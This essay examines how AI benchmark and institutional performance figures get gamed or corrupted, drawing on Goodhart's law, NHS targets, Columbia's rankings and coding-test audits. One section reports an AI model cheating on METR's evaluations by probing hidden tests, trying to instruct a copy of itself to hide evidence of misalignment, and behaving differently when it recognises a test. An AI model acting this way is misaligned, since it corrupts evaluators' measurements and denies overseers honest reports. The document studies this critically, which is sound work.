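OpenAI had a serious argument for preferring the Provider Adapter. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), it objected that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI's products do neither. When the company turned on the memory features, the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Provider Adapter score is more useful to a customer who will use Astra with those features, but comparing Astra with a rival requires results from equivalent conditions.

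The figures became misleading when people compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%, so the like-for-like gain was about 55 points, not 92. But TNW's headline gives the model too little credit. Sol had scored only 38.3% with similar memory features, although on a different set of games, so the harness can't account for most of Astra's result.

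### Why silence doesn't always give a company away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a version of an argument, now known as unraveling, that selective reporting should break down because buyers will suspect companies that stay silent. Suppose five AI companies have run the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If none of them publishes, buyers assume that each is average, at 50. The companies with 90 and 70 then gain by publishing. Buyers realise that the three silent companies average 30, so the company with 50 publishes too. The last two now average 20, which gives the company with 30 a reason to publish. Only the company with 10 stays silent, and buyers can infer that it scored worst.

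For this to happen, each company must have a result and buyers must know that it has one. AI companies can decline to run a test, and outsiders often can't distinguish a company that never tested from one that tested and did badly. When companies test private variants on Arena, outsiders don't know how many results exist.

Developers can also mislead readers with a true score, by publishing one from a favourable harness or model version. The argument assumes that a company can stay silent but can't mislead when it does publish. Readers often can't check these scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies usually disclose some evaluations but often give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. None of the 13 companies in the study adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

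Publishing must also do a company no harm, or at least less harm than silence. A company can easily publish a safety score it already has, but details of training data can help competitors or support a copyright claim, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Companies may also have good reason to redact evidence about dangerous capabilities. Silence is therefore harder for readers to penalise, because the company could be protecting a secret instead of hiding a bad result.

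Buyers and companies also have to agree on which results are good. They mostly agree that higher accuracy is better, but a high score on a hacking test may attract a security firm and alarm a regulator. A company with such a score can't count on improving its reputation by either publishing the score or withholding it.

Finally, readers have to notice what is missing and hold it against the company. The Foundation Model Transparency Index should make this easier, because it checks companies against 100 indicators and gives no credit for information they withhold. If unraveling were working, scores should rise with repeated editions. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 but fell to 40 in 2025.

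The fall in the average score exaggerates how much information companies withdrew. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says the new edition added indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. It also scored four companies for the first time, and the published figures imply that these four averaged about 22. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. The way the researchers collected information also matters. In 2024 every company in the index submitted a report, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the evidence themselves for six companies, including Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points.

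Some of the decline was still real. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Wan and colleagues also found that all five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle of the table. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one, much like the hospital managers who told Goddard and Smith that they preferred the middle of the range.

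The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. The top three may score well because business customers ask for documentation before they buy and can go elsewhere if they don't get it, which is close to what the unraveling argument assumes. The public rarely has that leverage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI, and these companies have kept attracting users.

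A missing score is most informative when the developer has usually published it. If a developer published an honesty score for its last three models but not for the fourth, readers know that it can run the test, that publishing the score takes little effort and that a higher score is better. Unless the developer gives another reason for the omission, such as a fault in the benchmark, readers can reasonably suspect that the new score was disappointing.

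## Raising the number without improving what it stands for

A developer whose model gets a disappointing honesty score can leave the score out of the launch announcement or train the next model until the score goes up. The training may make the model more honest, or it may only teach the model to do well on that particular test. Improving the score without improving honesty is a form of gaming, which researchers studied in central banks, schools and hospitals long before AI models were benchmarked.

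### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once officials rely on it to control something. For example, if prices have risen faster after bank deposits grew, a government might restrict deposits to lower inflation. Banks and borrowers would then move their business into forms of credit that the official count leaves out, and deposits would stop predicting prices. The better-known version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", is a later paraphrase.

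Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, wrote about the indicators that governments use to judge social programmes. He argued that the more an indicator influences decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. The claim about distortion goes further than Goodhart's. If a school drills its pupils for an exam, the results become a worse guide to what they know, and the pupils may also learn less.

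### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four mechanisms behind such failures: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart requires only random error, so it affects every imperfect measure. If a score is true quality plus error, the highest scorer has usually had some luck, like the best of ten variants on Chatbot Arena. This does little harm when the errors are normally distributed, because a higher score still means a better model on average. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough, score and quality can become negatively correlated among the top scores.

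Suppose a company trains 1,000 versions of a coding model, with true skill averaging 60 and a standard deviation of 5. Five versions of average skill have found a bug in the marking software that adds 40 points to their scores. If the scores are otherwise accurate, the fifty highest scorers have an average true skill of about 69. The top five are the ones that found the bug, and their true skill averages 60. On average, the company would get a better model by picking at random from the top fifty than by taking the highest scorer.

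Extremal Goodhart happens when someone pushes a measure beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. Among chatbots that refuse between 60% and 90% of harmful requests, a higher refusal rate may well indicate a safer model. A developer that pushes the rate towards 100% may produce a model that also refuses to tell a nurse the maximum dose of a painkiller.

In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but acting on the measure breaks the correlation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of the length of a chatbot's answers. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so software that predicts human ratings may learn to score longer answers higher. A developer that selects for high predicted ratings then gets longer answers that are no better. Llama 4's long, heavily formatted replies on Chatbot Arena may have been an example.

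Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from those of the people using the measure. Suppose a government buys only from companies with at least a C+ in the AI Safety Index. A company just below the line could raise its grade by completing the institute's survey and publishing its chatbot's instructions, without making any model safer. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version with incentives a "cobra effect", after a possibly untrue story about people in colonial India breeding cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

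### Targets in the English health service

From 2001 the Department of Health rated NHS trusts in England, which run hospitals, ambulances and other services, from zero to three stars each year. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how the stars condensed about 50 kinds of target, with a few "key targets" given the most prominence. Managers of trusts that did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal.

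| Target | Reported improvement | Gaming reported |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients should spend no more than four hours in the department | The share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Hospitals cancelled operations and brought in extra staff during the measurement period, or kept patients waiting in ambulances outside |
| Ambulances should reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes | 3 of 32 trusts met the target in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 did in 2004–05 | Staff altered response times afterwards |
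| Nobody should wait more than 12 months for a planned admission by March 2003 | Almost nobody in England did | Auditors found deliberate misreporting at 3 of the 41 trusts they checked |

The ambulance data show most clearly how investigators can detect gaming. Around the eight-minute mark, the number of calls should fall gradually as response times lengthen. In about a third of trusts, inspectors instead found an abrupt break there, and one trust had a large spike at exactly eight minutes. The inspectors used the number of calls answered in the eighth minute to predict the number in the ninth. In most of the suspicious cases, the actual number fell outside the 95% prediction range. Staff had apparently recorded calls that took slightly over eight minutes as having met the target.

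These alterations can't explain most of the improvement. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* reports an estimate that even the largest ones improved a trust's result by at most 6%, compared with gains of up to 20% since 1999. Wales and Scotland adopted the same eight-minute target without star ratings, and their services were reaching fewer than 60% of life-threatening calls in time. But looser definitions may have further inflated the English results. The share of emergency calls that trusts classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and trusts started the clock at different moments.

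Patient surveys support a similar conclusion about emergency departments. The proportion of patients who said they had spent less than four hours there rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05. That is a real improvement, but the official figure for 2004–05 was 96%.

Some of the improvement came from making care worse for patients the targets didn't cover. One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Its records showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and a parliamentary committee thought this was probably an underestimate. The waiting times the hospital reported for new patients could still have been accurate.

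Bevan and Hood blame weak auditing for letting gaming continue. Trusts supplied much of the data that determined their own ratings, and nobody checked it systematically. Evidence of gaming emerged mostly by chance, from particular inquiries and anecdotes. If a trust reported meeting a target, ministers couldn't tell whether care had improved all round, unmeasured care had got worse, staff had defeated the target's purpose, or someone had falsified the records. Ministers also had little reason to find out, because good results made the government look successful. Bevan and Hood compare them to Soviet supervisors, who tolerated or even encouraged gaming because the state judged them by the same figures as the factories they oversaw.

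They expect the problem to spread if nobody fills this "audit hole", because honest managers learn that they lose out to those who game the numbers. Later evidence supports their concern. A 2006 audit found that 6 of 31 ambulance trusts had failed to record response times accurately. Control-room staff at one of them, Wiltshire, changed the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006, although inspectors had identified the trust as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier.

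### Training towards the test

An AI developer can raise a score without altering any records. Suppose hacking puzzles make up 40% of a public coding test, and a model solves half of the puzzles and half of the other tasks. Its developer pays contractors to write thousands of similar puzzles and trains the model on them. The model now solves 90% of the puzzles and 52% of the other tasks, so its test score rises from 50% to 67%. A customer whose work is 2% hacking puzzles sees the success rate rise from 50% to just under 53%.

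A related problem in statistics is overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and does worse on new data. The developer in this example hasn't copied any test questions, so a search for leaked answers like those that damaged the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would find nothing. It may not even have intended to game the test. The training is useful to any customers who want help with hacking puzzles, and the score misleads only people who assume it applies to other work.

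Critics of METR's time horizon chart have argued that developers could easily train models for the tasks behind it. METR published the tasks' topics. In 2025 the leading models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and only 14 tasks in the original set were that long, many of them hacking puzzles or machine-learning exercises. A developer could buy or generate similar exercises to train on, and success on one or two more of the 14 tasks would noticeably lengthen its model's horizon.

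Leaving material out of training could matter just as much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours but none of the six that took two to four hours. Most of those six were hacking puzzles, and one critic suspected that Anthropic had avoided training on them for safety reasons. The critic was guessing, but a horizon can depend heavily on a few tasks of one kind.

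Defenders of the chart reply that its trend covers about six years of models and that researchers have found exponential growth in other data sets too, so fourteen tasks can't account for all of it. METR has also enlarged its task set since. These are good answers to the claim that the whole trend is an artefact, but they help less with a comparison between two particular models, one of which may have had more practice at METR's kind of task. Most horizons changed by only 5% to 10% when METR removed its public tasks, but that was a check for leaked solutions. It doesn't rule out an advantage from practice on a topic, which would help a model with private tasks too.

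### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

A model can also game a test while taking it. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions, and this code revealed information about the hidden tests METR used for marking. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer.

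The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not published |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is equivalent to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

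METR considers none of the three figures robust. If the model cheated on a task that it could have solved honestly, counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do and produces an estimate far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the attempts leaves METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

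METR can reclassify only the cheating it detects, so any cheating it missed still counts as success. It also believes that the wording of its prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different evaluator might have got different numbers from the same model.

METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerously capable. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It did not believe the model could fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it came mainly from evidence other than the time horizon.

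### When the measured thing can respond

Managers and staff did the gaming in the English health service, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the model being measured, found the loopholes itself, and nobody at OpenAI needed to want it to. Developers often train models by rewarding them for passing automated tests, which can reinforce any method that passes, including one that exploits a bug. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* said in 2022 that adversarial Goodhart was not expected in its experiments because the models weren't capable enough, but warned that later ones might be.

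When monitoring catches a model cheating less often, it can be hard to tell whether the model has improved. Suppose a model cheats 100 times and its developer's monitoring catches 80 of them. After retraining, the monitoring catches 8. The new model may have cheated 10 times, with the monitoring still catching 80%, or it may have cheated 80 times and become so much better at concealment that the monitoring caught only 10%. The developer would publish the same drop from 80 to 8 in both cases.

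For this reason, METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect this behaviour and was willing to report it, OpenAI would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. An outside evaluator can't determine whether a model is evading detection just by running more tests before release, because it would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

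Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, can also inflate its safety score, because the model may behave better in the test than in use. Suppose a model recognises 60% of test conversations and behaves perfectly in those, but gives a harmful answer in 5% of the rest. The test will show a failure rate of 2%, while users whose conversations the model never mistakes for tests will experience a rate of 5%. METR reported "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not publish a rate.

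A monitoring method that works well on old records can fail once the person being monitored knows about it. Bevan and Hood's study gives a human example. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. Statistical monitoring of deaths, applied to the historical records, would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood doubt that it would have worked if he had known the threshold, because he seemed able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion.

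### Hidden tests, new tests and more tests

Keeping a test secret makes it harder to train for. Bevan and Hood suggest publishing the procedure in advance and the details afterwards, while leaving some uncertainty about what inspectors will check. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on.

When questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for errors or judge whether they match the label on the score. Secrecy is also difficult to maintain. An evaluator who tests a model over the internet sends every question to the developer's computers and has to trust the developer not to keep them. The evaluator must also hide the answers from the model, and METR failed to do this in at least one task.

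Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from leaks and removes the luck that helped a model win on the old test. But long tasks are expensive to replace. If an evaluator wants 50 new tasks of 16 hours each and pays three people to complete each one, it needs 2,400 hours of skilled work, more than a year for one full-time employee, before counting any failed attempts. New tasks may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so a change in score may come from the tasks rather than the model. The evaluator can keep some old tasks to link the two versions, but developers have had the longest time to prepare for those.

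The evidence for adding more measures, probably the most popular remedy, is weak. Star ratings covered about 50 kinds of target, and trusts still gamed them. Bevan and Hood cite an economic model by Holmström and Milgrom, which shows that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will prevent serious distortion if they leave out important parts of the job. People shift their effort towards what is measured, just as some surgeons reportedly avoid high-risk cases when their patients' death rates are published.

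A second measure helps more when the same trick can't improve both. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* recommends recording how often crews restart a patient's heart after a cardiac arrest. If response times improve and that figure doesn't, somebody should ask how the ambulance trust achieved its faster times. *Does Performance Monitoring Work?* (Burgess, Propper and Wilson, 2002) found that gaming also appeared common in British public services outside health care, and suggested using data the measured organisation can't manipulate. For police forces, it proposed the British Crime Survey, which asks the public about their experience of crime, so a police officer can't improve the result by failing to record a burglary.

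An AI equivalent would be a regular, independent survey asking customers how often they had to correct or redo a model's work. A developer couldn't improve that figure by practising on METR's topics, nor could the model by finding a bug in the marking software. But the results would arrive months after a model's release, and a developer whose customers gave its model harder work would look worse than it deserved.

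## Underlying data that nobody has checked

The ambulance staff in Wiltshire who altered nearly 600 response times left false records for everyone who later used their trust's results. Wrong data can also come from well-meaning people or from a test that doesn't work. A publisher who uses wrong data will publish a wrong figure even when following the stated method exactly.

### Four defects behind the same figure

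Suppose a developer announces that 4% of its chatbot's replies were harmful, because staff counted 40 harmful replies in a random sample of 1,000. The sample actually contained 60. The other 20 could have gone uncounted in four ways.

| Defect | Meaning | How the developer loses 20 harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Someone makes an unintended mistake in recording or calculating | An engineer pastes an old spreadsheet over part of the new one |
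| Favourable classification | Someone chooses a disputable category because it improves the result | Staff file 20 borderline replies under "low quality" instead of "harmful" |
| Fabrication | Someone records what they know to be untrue | A manager types 40 where the log has 60 |
| Faulty measuring instrument | The test gives wrong readings even when everyone uses it as instructed | The software that detects harmful replies misses those in Spanish |

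A dashboard, a web page of charts fed by a database, would show 4% in every case, with the same 95% confidence interval of about 2.8% to 5.2%, which excludes the true rate. Daily updates and decimal places make a figure look as if someone has checked it, but they reflect only how the records are processed after they are entered.

Each defect needs a different check. Recalculating the rate from the original log would reveal the spreadsheet error and what the manager did. It wouldn't reveal the problem with the Spanish replies, because the faulty software produced the log. Someone would have to reread the conversations to find that. Favourable classification is the hardest to prove, since it differs from an honest disagreement mainly in motive.

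### Nursing-home stars

Since December 2008 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, has rated nursing homes from one to five stars to help families choose. The rating combines health inspections, staffing levels and quality measures such as how many residents have serious falls. State inspectors do the inspections, but the homes reported their own staffing and quality data. Katie Thomas reported in the New York Times in 2014 that CMS accepted this data largely without checking it.

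The overall rating started from the inspection result, and a home could gain one star for high staffing and another for top quality measures. A home that inspectors rated at three stars could therefore reach five on data it had supplied itself. The staffing reports covered only the two weeks before an inspection. Because inspections came about once a year, a manager could guess roughly when to bring in extra nurses, and an accurate report of those two weeks would then be misleading about the rest of the year.

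Congress called for staffing data from payrolls in its 2010 health care law. CMS began to require the data in 2016 and used them in its nursing home ratings from April 2018. Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News found that seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, with an average drop of 12%. Some of the drop may come from the change in method, because payroll reports leave out meal breaks and unpaid overtime. In July 2018, CMS cut almost 1,400 homes to one star for staffing because they had too few registered nurses or hadn't supplied payroll data to show otherwise.

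Payroll records did not improve the quality measures. In *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls* (2020), Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry used hospital bills to identify 150,828 major-injury falls among nursing-home residents. The homes had reported only 57.5% of them. It is unclear from the bills whether staff forgot the rest or left them out on purpose, but a home that reported every fall would have looked worse than one that didn't.

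### Columbia University and U.S. News

U.S. News & World Report ranks American universities partly on numbers that the universities send it. Columbia rose from 18th in 1988 to joint 2nd in the 2022 edition, published in autumn 2021. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, wondered why. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022), he compared the figures Columbia had sent to U.S. News with others it had published elsewhere.

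| Figure | Columbia's figure in the ranking | Thaddeus's result | His main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% | Online course directory |
| Full-time faculty with the top degree in their field | 100% | At most 96% | College bulletin |
| Faculty who are full-time | 96.5% | 74.1% | Columbia's report to the government |
| Students per faculty member | 6 | 8 to 11 | Enrolment and faculty counts |

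Columbia reported two different full-time faculty percentages, and the gap comes almost entirely from one input, the number of part-time faculty. The formula counts each part-time teacher as a third of a person. Columbia told U.S. News that it had 1,601 full-time and 173 part-time faculty outside medicine, and 1,601 / (1,601 + 173/3) is 96.5%. It told the government that it had 1,583 full-time and 1,662 part-time, which gives 74.1%. Thaddeus could not explain the gap, so it would be wrong to call it fabrication.

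The spending figure looks more like favourable classification. Columbia told the government, whose data U.S. News uses, that it spent $3.1 billion on instruction in 2019–20, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Its financial statements for that year listed about $2.1 billion for instruction and educational administration, and $1.2 billion for patient care. The government report didn't list patient care, yet the totals in the two documents were identical. The ranking counted instruction spending in full but only about a third of research spending, so the choice of category mattered. The two documents may follow different accounting rules, but New York University, which also runs hospitals, kept patient care out of its instruction figure.

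Thaddeus found no inaccuracy in Columbia's 96% graduation rate, but the U.S. News method leaves out transfer students, who made up over 30% of new undergraduates. Including them would have lowered the rate to 92% and moved Columbia from 6th to 26th on that measure. Checking the data more carefully wouldn't have fixed this, because the omission was in the method.

U.S. News asked Columbia to confirm its data in March 2022, the month after the investigation appeared. According to Higher Ed Dive, the university at first stood by its figures, then withdrew from the next ranking in June because it hadn't finished its review. U.S. News removed Columbia from the current list in July. In September, Columbia admitted errors on class size and degrees in *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022). The new figures, which a consulting firm had reviewed, were 57% for small classes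 in autumn 2021 and 95.3% for degrees. U.S. News, which ranks colleges even if they send it no data, moved Columbia from 2nd to 18th that month, according to TaxProf Blog's *Columbia's U.S. News Ranking Plummets From 2 to 18* (2022).

In 2025 Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by former students, according to Reuters' *Columbia to pay $9 million to settle lawsuit* (2025). About 22,000 people who had attended since 2016 could apply, and TaxProf Blog's *Columbia Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over Its Submission of Incorrect Data* (2025) put the payment at about $273 each if all of them did.

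### Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The Bank's staff gathered the data from private-sector contributors in each country, not from the governments being ranked. The trouble began when the Bank's managers disliked the result.

In October 2017 the World Bank's *Doing Business* team sent its 2018 report to the printer with China in 85th place, down from 78th. Chinese officials had complained about the ranking for months, and the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital. The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate what happened next. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the events from emails, building access records and more than three dozen interviews.

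Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to recalculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. She asked the team to try using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores instead of their weighted average, but that would have raised other countries' scores too. A small group then searched China's record for data points open to "reasonable question" and changed three. One change gave China more credit for a law on secured lending, though experts disagreed about the law's effect. China's score rose by nearly a point, and the published report ranked it 78th.

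The change was improper because the group chose the extra credit for its effect on China's rank. On its own, the credit might pass as a fair reading of a difficult law, so an auditor who examined only the final score and the text of the law could easily have approved it.

Machen and colleagues found that Simeon Djankov, a senior official, told the team preparing the 2020 report to find a way to remove Jordan from the top of the list of most improved countries. A staff member travelled to Jordan and confirmed that its data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Djankov also had the team leave out three of Azerbaijan's reforms. BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reported that Saudi Arabia lost first place in the corrected results and Azerbaijan joined the ten most improved.

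Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, according to niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. Djankov denied any part in revising the 2018 report. The lawyers found no proof that Kim ordered improper changes. They didn't recheck the data themselves, because the Bank's earlier reviews had established that the irregularities existed.

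Members of the Doing Business team finally reported the changes in June 2020, after Djankov had left. Many had feared for their jobs, and some on short contracts feared having to leave the United States. The World Bank (2020) published corrections and an internal audit that December, and the World Bank (2021) ended the report the following September. The Bank also sold advice to governments, including on matters that the ranking measured, and Saudi Arabia was a large customer. The Bank therefore had a commercial interest in its clients rising in the ranking.

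### Coding tests that reject correct answers

With AI benchmarks, the fault is often in the test itself. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems that developers had already solved in open-source projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. It writes its own fix, which software checks with tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

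OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI chose the ones that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In about a third of the 138, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For instance, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description. In almost a fifth, the tests checked for extra features that the model hadn't been asked to add.

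The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because problems that a strong model keeps failing are more likely to be broken. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the 500, but the true share could be higher because the engineers didn't examine 362 of them. They were also unlikely to find tests so lenient that they accept a bad repair, since those would mostly be among the problems o3 passed.

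Overly strict tests make models look less capable than they are. This matters for safety as well as marketing, because OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Contamination, where a model has seen test material during training, makes models look more capable than they are. OpenAI noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible, enough to add 6.2 points to a score. In one, the hidden tests required an option that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the option from the software's release notes.

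OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns per problem. For some problems, each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description. This shows that all three had seen part of the benchmark, but OpenAI didn't publish how often this happened, so nobody can correct the models' scores for it.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all 731), while a separate review, with five engineers per task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate is roughly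 30%. Unlike the 59.4%, this estimate covers the whole public set, but it misses any broken task that the filter didn't flag.

A model that scores 80.3% fails only 144 of the 731 tasks. If at least 200 are broken, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, which the engineers picked as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark. Models may also have guessed the missing details or found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a model's score.

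OpenAI had an obvious interest in both audits. Before the first one, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and a company whose models have stopped improving on a test has good reason to suspect the test. But OpenAI also published evidence that its own model had seen the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by an outsider, reached a similar conclusion about the newer benchmark. It audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable.

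### FrontierMath's errors

FrontierMath contains research-level mathematics problems written by experts, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 on 12 June 2026. These changes affected 42% of the 350 problems then in the benchmark, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4, the hardest group. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI's FrontierMath Audit Found Errors in 42% of Problems* reports that AI helped with the audit. Epoch's changelog doesn't separate wrong answers from smaller faults, so the 42% doesn't measure how often the old version marked correct answers wrong.

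According to Epoch AI, mathematicians had earlier reviewed each problem when it was new, and second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20. Epoch AI later knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious, according to *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Random selection protects an estimate from an unrepresentative sample, but not from reviewers who overlook mistakes. If the real rate was already near 42%, the second reviews caught only about one faulty problem in eight. This comparison is rough because the set of problems changed between the two checks.

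An outsider found one error because Epoch had published a few sample problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that a formula in the first example made no sense as written. The mathematician who had set the problem confirmed the mistake, and Epoch fixed it. Readers could not check the private problems. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has exclusive access to some of them, so one of the companies being measured could inspect more of the test than the public could.

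### Who could look, and who wanted to

| Figure | Who exposed the problem | Time in use before correction or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing-home staffing | Journalists, then payroll data | Over nine years |
| Columbia's place in the 2022 ranking | A professor using public records | About ten months |
| China's place in Doing Business 2018 | The Bank's own staff | Just over three years |
| SWE-bench Verified scores | OpenAI, which had built the set | Eighteen months |
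| FrontierMath Tier 4 scores | Epoch, which runs the benchmark | Eleven months |

Some of the practices lasted longer than these periods suggest. Columbia had reported a ratio of six students per faculty member every year since 2008. People also could not undo the decisions they had made in the meantime. A family that chose a nursing home in 2012 could not choose again in 2018, and the students who enrolled at Columbia received at most a small payment.

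In most of these cases, the people with the best access had little reason to look or good reason to keep quiet. A nursing home gained nothing by finding that it had overstated its staffing. Bank employees knew about China's data from the start, but thought they could lose their jobs for reporting it. U.S. News could have asked Columbia for its calculations in any year, but waited until a professor had publicly made the comparison. OpenAI began its audit when a faulty benchmark was holding down its models' scores, and a developer has much less reason to audit a test that inflates its models' scores.

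Thaddeus had a reason to check Columbia's figures and could do so without anyone's permission. Columbia posted its class sizes online, the Internet Archive kept old copies, and the law required the university to report its faculty numbers to the government. Most leading universities also publish a Common Data Set, a standard form that lets outsiders check many of their figures, but Columbia didn't at the time. Universities that openly listed teachers without doctorates lost ground in the ranking to Columbia, which claimed to have none. An outsider who doubts Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its research has no equivalent of Columbia's class directory to check it against.

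Open data can be corrected only if someone responds to reports of errors. The LessWrong auditor reported the faults in SWE-Bench Pro to its maintainers and got no reply, and the benchmark stayed in wide use until a large company reached the same conclusion. Publishing the data also has a drawback for AI tests that it doesn't have for class sizes. The open records that let outsiders find the bad problems in SWE-bench Verified also let models learn the answers.

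## Anthropic's published development metrics and METR's checks

Outsiders can check claims about Anthropic's research only if the company opens its records, which it partly did in the second half of 2026. On 17 September it published three measurements of its own AI development, including the claim that Claude "leads" 26% of the research. By then METR had spent five weeks examining the company's internal data to see whether AI was speeding up that research. METR published its findings on 5 November.

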